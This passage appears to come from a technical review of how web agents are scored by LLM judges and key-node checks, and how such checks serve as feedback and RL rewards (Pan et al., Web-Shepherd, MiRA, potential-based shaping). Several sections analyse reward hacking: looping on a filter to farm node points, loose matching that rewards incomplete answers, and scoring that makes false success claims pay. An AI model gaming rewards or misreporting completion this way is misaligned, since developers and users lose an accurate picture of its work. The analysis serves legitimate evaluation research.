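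Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log and answers yes, no or "abstain" for each item. It abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence. The score leaves those items out:

score = items marked yes ÷ (items marked yes + items marked no)

An attempt with six yeses, two noes and two abstentions scores 75%, but it would score 60% if abstentions counted as failures. Key-node checks have no option to abstain, so when the software fails to record a click, the check fails just as if the agent had never clicked. With abstentions allowed, an attempt with little evidence can get a high score from one or two items, so Qin and colleagues also report the share of items that the judge could decide.

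#### When every item passes and the task fails

In one attempt at a sales-analysis task, the log supported all nine checklist items, giving a score of 100%, but the file the agent saved failed the official test. Qin and colleagues offer a second version of the score that counts the official result as a tenth item, which gives 9 out of 10. This prevents a perfect score for a failed task, although 90% may still be generous for a file the user can't use.

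To find out how often such mismatches matter, they compared the scores with the official results. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would get 0.5, and scoring that perfectly separated passing from failing attempts would get 1. The checklist got 0.689, while a single overall rating from the same judge model got 0.619. In a paired analysis, the estimated improvement was 0.056, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118, so there may be no improvement.

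Five annotators who rated progress from the same logs alone also had trouble telling passing attempts from failing ones, which averaged 8.86 and 7.88 out of 10. The logs often didn't show what was wrong with the final file, and in those cases neither a person nor a model could find the error from the logs. The checklist agreed with 73.0% of the annotators' preferences between two attempts, compared with 61.3% for the overall rating.

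But the judge also made mistakes. Qin and colleagues took items that it had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to no or abstain in 78.1% of cases and still accepted the item in the other 21.9%.

Testers on live sites could freeze their checklist items, require quotations and let the judge abstain. But they would not have the official tests, which already covered 82% of the items in these checklists, and they could not use an official result to catch a case like the nine-out-of-nine attempt.

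### Cost and changes of judge

Coded checks cost almost nothing to run, since only semantic matches need a language model. A judge needs no recorded path or element addresses, but the tester must pay for its model calls on every attempt. Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps on Odysseys. Assuming one screenshot per step, WebJudge would make about 83 calls per attempt, one for each screenshot plus one for the key points and one for the verdict. The item judge would make about six calls, but each would include all 81 screenshots. Scoring one agent on the whole benchmark this way would mean processing roughly 100,000 images.

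Xue and colleagues reduced the cost by training a small model, WebJudge-7B, to select the screenshots, so each attempt needs only two calls to a commercial model. They trained it on attempts by three of their six agents. On attempts by the other three, the cheaper method agreed with people 86.0% of the time, compared with 84.1% when o4-mini did everything, so it seems to be at least as accurate.

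A judge can also change over time, because a company can update or withdraw the model behind it. Odysseys uses a preview version of Gemini, which Google may not offer for long. If a team had scored Operator with GPT-4o and later with o4-mini, Operator's measured success rate would have fallen from 71.8% to 58.3% without any change in the agent.

A tester might try to correct for a judge's known errors. If *f* is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes and *m* is the share of successful attempts that it fails, then:

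corrected success rate = (measured success rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*)

For Operator with o4-mini, *f* is 17% and *m* is 16%, and the formula reproduces the human figure of 61.3%. But one agent's error rates may not apply to another. Correcting the score of Claude Computer Use 3.7 with Operator's rates lowers it from 47.3% to 44.9%, further from the 56.3% that people gave it.

A team can compare an old judge with a new one more safely by saving the screenshots and actions from each attempt and running both judges on them. Online-Mind2Web provides human labels for individual tasks along with WebJudge's results, so a team can test a new judge before adopting it. As agents improve, the team will also need labels for newer attempts, because the old labels don't show how the judge handles new kinds of mistakes.

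Testers can also run coded checks and a judge on the same attempts and ask people to review only the attempts where the two disagree. In the Yelp example, the agent that searched for "moving companies" would fail the coded checks but satisfy the judge, and a reviewer could quickly see that the search term was the problem. This approach would still miss attempts that both methods get wrong in the same way, such as one that sets every filter correctly on a page that ignores them.

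## Key nodes as feedback during a task and as a training reward

When developers use key nodes only to evaluate an agent, the agent never sees them or learns from the result. Developers can also use the nodes to tell an agent during an attempt how much of the task it has done, or to train a model by rewarding it for each node it reaches. Either use may produce a better agent, but both make the nodes a weaker test, because a high score may then mean only that the agent has learned to pass the checks.

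### Pan and colleagues' feedback experiment

Pan and colleagues tested feedback on a random sample of 130 Mind2Web-Live tasks. Alongside the model that chooses actions, they ran a second model, which they call a reward module although it is not used for training. It takes in the agent's earlier thoughts and actions and the current page, then classifies the task as unfinished, finished or stuck in a loop. It also rates progress as 1, 3, 7, 9 or 10 and gives reasons.

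In some runs, the module also received a task guide that GPT-4 wrote from the human annotations, including the recorded actions and addresses. The guide listed every key node as a condition for finishing. Pan and colleagues call this a "human-labeled reward", but no person judged progress during the attempts.

| Model choosing actions | Model judging progress | Guide | Completion rate | Success rate | Steps per node |
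|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | – | 46.9% | 16.9% | 3.77 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | No | 42.1% | 13.8% | 3.07 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Yes | 52.3% | 12.3% | 3.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4V | No | 42.4% | 8.5% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4V | Yes | 51.3% | 12.3% | 2.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 34.6% | 13.8% | 5.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | No | 36.6% | 10.8% | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Yes | 43.6% | 13.8% | 3.28 |

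Pan and colleagues conclude that agents benefit from the module only when it has the guide. The completion rates support this, since the guide added 7 to 10 points in all three pairs of runs. The success rates don't, because neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 finished more tasks with the guided module than with no module. GPT-4 finished 16 of the 130 tasks with the guided module and 22 with no module, while GPT-3.5 finished 18 either way.

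GPT-4's 5.4-point rise and 4.6-point fall could both be due to chance, given how much repeated runs varied in the main experiments.

GPT-4's success rate without the module is also uncertain. An appendix to the paper gives the same completion rate and steps per node, but a success rate of 20.1%. The appendix labels these as results for the training set, yet all three of its figures for GPT-3.5 match those for the 130 tasks. If 20.1% is right, success fell by almost eight points with the module.

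The module could also end an attempt by declaring the task finished. Stopping too early can make an agent miss the last node, which lowers completion a little but turns a success into a failure. At 4.5 nodes per task, GPT-4's attempts lasted roughly eight steps without the module and six with the unguided module, so early stopping may have hurt the unguided runs. Attempts with the guide lasted about eight steps, so their low success rate probably has another cause.

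The guide lists the same key nodes that the test checks, so some of the gain in completion may come from steering the agent along the annotator's route. To find out whether the feedback helps users, someone would have to judge the finished attempts without using the key nodes.

### The human alignment score

Pan and colleagues used their human alignment score to check whether these agents stopped at the right time. The score relies on human annotations of whether the task was complete, and the table gives its full rules.

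| How the attempt ends | Score |
|---|---|
| The task is complete and the agent signals this | 1 |
| The task is complete but the agent doesn't signal it | 0.95 |
| The task is incomplete but the agent signals completion | Share of key nodes reached |
| The task is incomplete at the step limit | 0.8 × share of key nodes reached |

The guide raised GPT-4's score from 0.430 to 0.506. However, it also raised completion by ten points, and the score rises whenever an agent reaches more nodes, even if the agent is no better at judging when to stop.

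Pan and colleagues don't explain the sizes of the two penalties, and with these sizes an agent can expect a higher score from falsely claiming success than from continuing. An agent that has reached six of seven nodes scores 0.86 for a false claim and 0.69 if it runs out of steps, so continuing raises its expected score only if its chance of finishing is above 55%.

In four of the seven runs with a module, the average score is higher than the completion rate. For example, GPT-4 judging itself without the guide has an average score of 0.430 and a completion rate of 42.1%. This couldn't happen if key nodes decided whether a task was complete and the completion rate was averaged over tasks, because no attempt could score more than the share of nodes it reached. The explanation could be that Pan and colleagues calculated completion by pooling the nodes from all tasks, or that human judges accepted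 some attempts with a missing node.

### Feedback from a model trained to judge progress

Feedback can raise success when the judge is better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained a small model to write a checklist from the instruction and estimate how far an action advances each item. Its training data included about 40,000 comparisons between a good action and a worse one. For each item, the model gives a probability that the answer is "yes", "in progress" or "no". An action's score is the average over the items of

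P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress)

The researchers tested the model, called Web-Shepherd, on WebArena-Lite, a corrected set of 165 WebArena tasks. At each step, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions, Web-Shepherd scored them, and the software carried out the one with the highest score. Success rose from 23.64% (39 tasks) to 34.55% (57 tasks). When GPT-4o-mini scored the actions itself, success was 24.24% with a checklist and 15.75% without one.

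In a separate test, Web-Shepherd gave written feedback and the agent revised any action that scored lower than the previous one. This raised the success rate to 27.88%, a gain of seven tasks. These results are based on WebArena's own checks, so the agent couldn't succeed by satisfying the checklist alone.

The checklists can still be wrong. Chae and colleagues found some that assumed a site had a filter when it didn't. They suggest using the scores as a training reward but leave that for future work, so their results concern only feedback during a task.

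### Why a reward for success alone teaches slowly

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. Software then adjusts the model to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is close to what the user wants, but it often gives the software no information about which actions to make more likely.

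The Yelp task of finding a mover in Honolulu has seven key nodes. An agent with an independent 50% chance of reaching each node would finish the task in 0.8% of its attempts, and would have a 95% chance of failing six attempts in a row. If only finishing were rewarded, all six rewards would then be zero, even if one attempt reached six nodes and another only one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task, so a group with equal rewards provides no training signal.

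Even when an attempt succeeds, the reward doesn't show which actions helped, a problem known as credit assignment. Rewarding each node partly solves both problems, because the attempt that reached six nodes now scores higher and the agent receives points soon after the actions that led to them.

This matters because many failed attempts get partway. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, analysed failures on WebArena's 812 tasks. In 42% to 49% of failures across the untrained models they examined, the agent got stuck repeating itself midway.

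### Exact-match and partial-credit rewards

Partial credit can also go to the parts of an answer instead of to intermediate pages. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) studies questions with several parts, such as the submission deadlines for each track of a conference. The researchers compared two kinds of reward on logged training samples:

| Reward | Samples | Samples with a non-zero reward |
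|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the stored answer | 1,456 | 95 (6.5%) |
| Partial credit from a language model | 80 | 28 (35.0%) |

They describe the comparison as a diagnostic of how sparse the rewards are, not a controlled experiment, because the samples differ in size, and they warn that it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the judge may have given credit to some wrong answers. The researchers also didn't train two agents that differed only in this reward, so their figures show that partial credit produces a signal more often, but not that it trains a better agent.

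For their main experiments, they trained three versions of an eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO. All three used the same reward but different training questions:

reward = correctness + 0.3 × format + 0.5 × process

Software calculated the correctness score by loosely matching each part of the answer. The format score measured whether the reply had the right structure, and the process score measured whether the agent used its tools productively.

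The best version gave a final answer to 96.0% of 150 test questions, up from 50.7% before training. The share of fully correct answers rose much less, from 22.0% to 33.3%.

Two attempts show how the reward could encourage weak answers. In one, the agent stopped after six rounds with an answer that scored 0 for correctness but 0.8 for format and process. In the other, it had to list animated series from the Angry Birds franchise. It found two of seven items and stopped, yet received 1.58 out of 1.8 because the loose matching gave it 0.78 for correctness.

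The researchers suggest cutting the format and process weights to 0.1 or less and rewarding process only when the answer is at least partly correct. With weights of 0.1, the first attempt would score at most 0.1. The second would still score 0.98 out of 1.2, so the matching rule would also need fixing.

### When collecting nodes pays better than finishing

Rewards for key nodes can create the same problem. Suppose a developer gives an agent one point each time a check passes and two more for finishing the Yelp task, with a limit of 16 actions. The agent can finish in eight actions and score nine points. It can also score 13 points for the same result by reaching six nodes in seven actions, unticking and re-ticking a filter four times, and then sorting the list with its last action.

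Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a similar problem when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded progress, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Paying for each node only once stops the loop, but the agent may still prefer nodes to success. Compare two ways of doing the Yelp task:

- **Clicking through the site:** The agent always reaches six nodes but manages to sort the list, and so finish, only 10% of the time.
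- **Typing the complete address:** The address works 40% of the time and passes every check at once. Otherwise, the agent reaches only the node for being on Yelp.

The average rewards are:

- Clicking: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3 points
- Typing: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2 points

Training would favour clicking, although typing finishes four times as many tasks. The bonus for finishing would have to exceed nine points for typing to earn more reward. A developer can't choose a safe bonus without knowing these probabilities.

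### Potential-based reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of added reward never changes which policy is best, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. The added reward must have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state before an action and s′ is the state after it. The potential, Φ, can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In a task that finishes, the potential must also end at a fixed value, normally zero.

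The proof is simplest when γ is 1. Adding up F over an attempt cancels every intermediate potential and leaves the final potential minus the initial one. The final potential is zero, and all attempts at a task start from the same state. The added rewards therefore have the same total whatever the agent does, so they can't change how policies rank.

For key nodes, the potential could be the number reached so far. The agent gains a point at each new node, then loses those points when the attempt ends. In the example, the policies' average rewards now differ only because of the two-point bonus for finishing. Clicking averages 0.2 points and typing 0.8, so training should now favour typing.

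The table shows which node rewards meet the condition when γ is 1.

| Reward | Meets the condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One point whenever a check passes | No | The agent can earn points in a loop |
| One point the first time it reaches a node | No | Attempts that reach more nodes keep more points |
| One point for each node gained and minus one for each lost | No | Loops earn nothing, but attempts still end with different totals |
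| The same, with any remaining points removed at the end | Yes | Every attempt has the same added total |

If a node stays counted once the agent has reached it, the state has to include a record of the nodes reached, since the current page may not show what the agent did earlier. If γ is below 1, the formula also subtracts a small amount for each action that doesn't change the count. For an agent that has reached six nodes, that amount is 6 × (1 − γ) points.

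Ng and colleagues proved that other bonuses may mislead an agent unless the developer knows more about the task. The potential can also change during training, according to the online chapter *Reward Shaping*, which credits that extension to Devlin and Kudenko (2012).

The drawback of this guarantee is that if a training method uses only the total reward for each attempt, shaping that changes every total equally gives it no new information. Shaping does help methods that estimate the value of individual actions, because the points arrive earlier. Wiewiora (2011, first published in 2003) proved that, for several such methods, this shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with better or worse estimates of those values.

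Shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If that reward requires a full key-node score, the agent still has to search Yelp for exactly "Movers", and a false pass still earns the full reward. If Yelp renamed its sorting parameter during training, an agent that sorted correctly would stop receiving the reward and might learn to do something else.

### A web agent trained on milestones

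Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent with a reward inspired by this formula. Their method, MiRA, uses milestones written in words instead of coded key nodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the milestones from the instruction and the first page, and judges which ones the agent has reached.

A second model learns to predict progress from successful attempts. Its training labels rise steadily between milestones. For example, if an attempt reaches the second of three milestones at step 4 and ends at step 9, progress is 0.67 at step 4, 0.80 at step 6 and 1 at step 9. The agent's reward is then

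r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the reward for success, P is the predicted progress and α controls the weight of the milestones. Wang and colleagues chose a moderate α because larger values lowered the success rate.

This formula leaves out γ, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply. With discounting, leaving out γ adds a small reward for every action that leaves the agent in a state with high predicted progress. The formula also doesn't return the potential to zero at the end, so an unfinished attempt can keep some credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold and rely on experiments instead.

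In their main comparison, they start with the same model, Gemma 3 12B, and use the same training budget for each reinforcement-learning method. They test on WebArena-Lite and on the larger, full WebArena.

| Training | 165 tasks | 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Then WebRL, which rewards only success | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Or MiRA | 43.0% | 30.4% |

MiRA finished about 13 more tasks than WebRL on the smaller set and 52 more on the larger one. Without the progress model, MiRA's success rate levelled off at about 35%, which suggests that the milestones caused much of the gain. Other parts of the method mattered too, since changing how it estimated the value of actions left the success rate at about 37%.

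The advantage was less certain with Llama 3.1 8B. MiRA reached 41.2% and WebRL 38.8%, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1 points, so chance could explain the difference. All these tests used WebArena's copied sites, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the gains carry over to other environments.

The milestones were a poor pass/fail test. Of the attempts that reached every milestone, 21% failed, and 40% of successful attempts were not credited with every milestone, either because the agent took another valid route or because the checker overlooked one. But success became more likely with each additional milestone reached, which made the milestones useful for training.

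Training also changed how the agent failed. The rate of getting stuck midway fell from about 33% after imitation to 21% after MiRA, while the rate of stopping with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the large reward for ending successfully, which encourages agents to stop while still uncertain. They also found that the judge supplying that reward often gave credit for reaching the right final page without checking the answer. Adding milestones would not fix this, because the error is in the reward for finishing.
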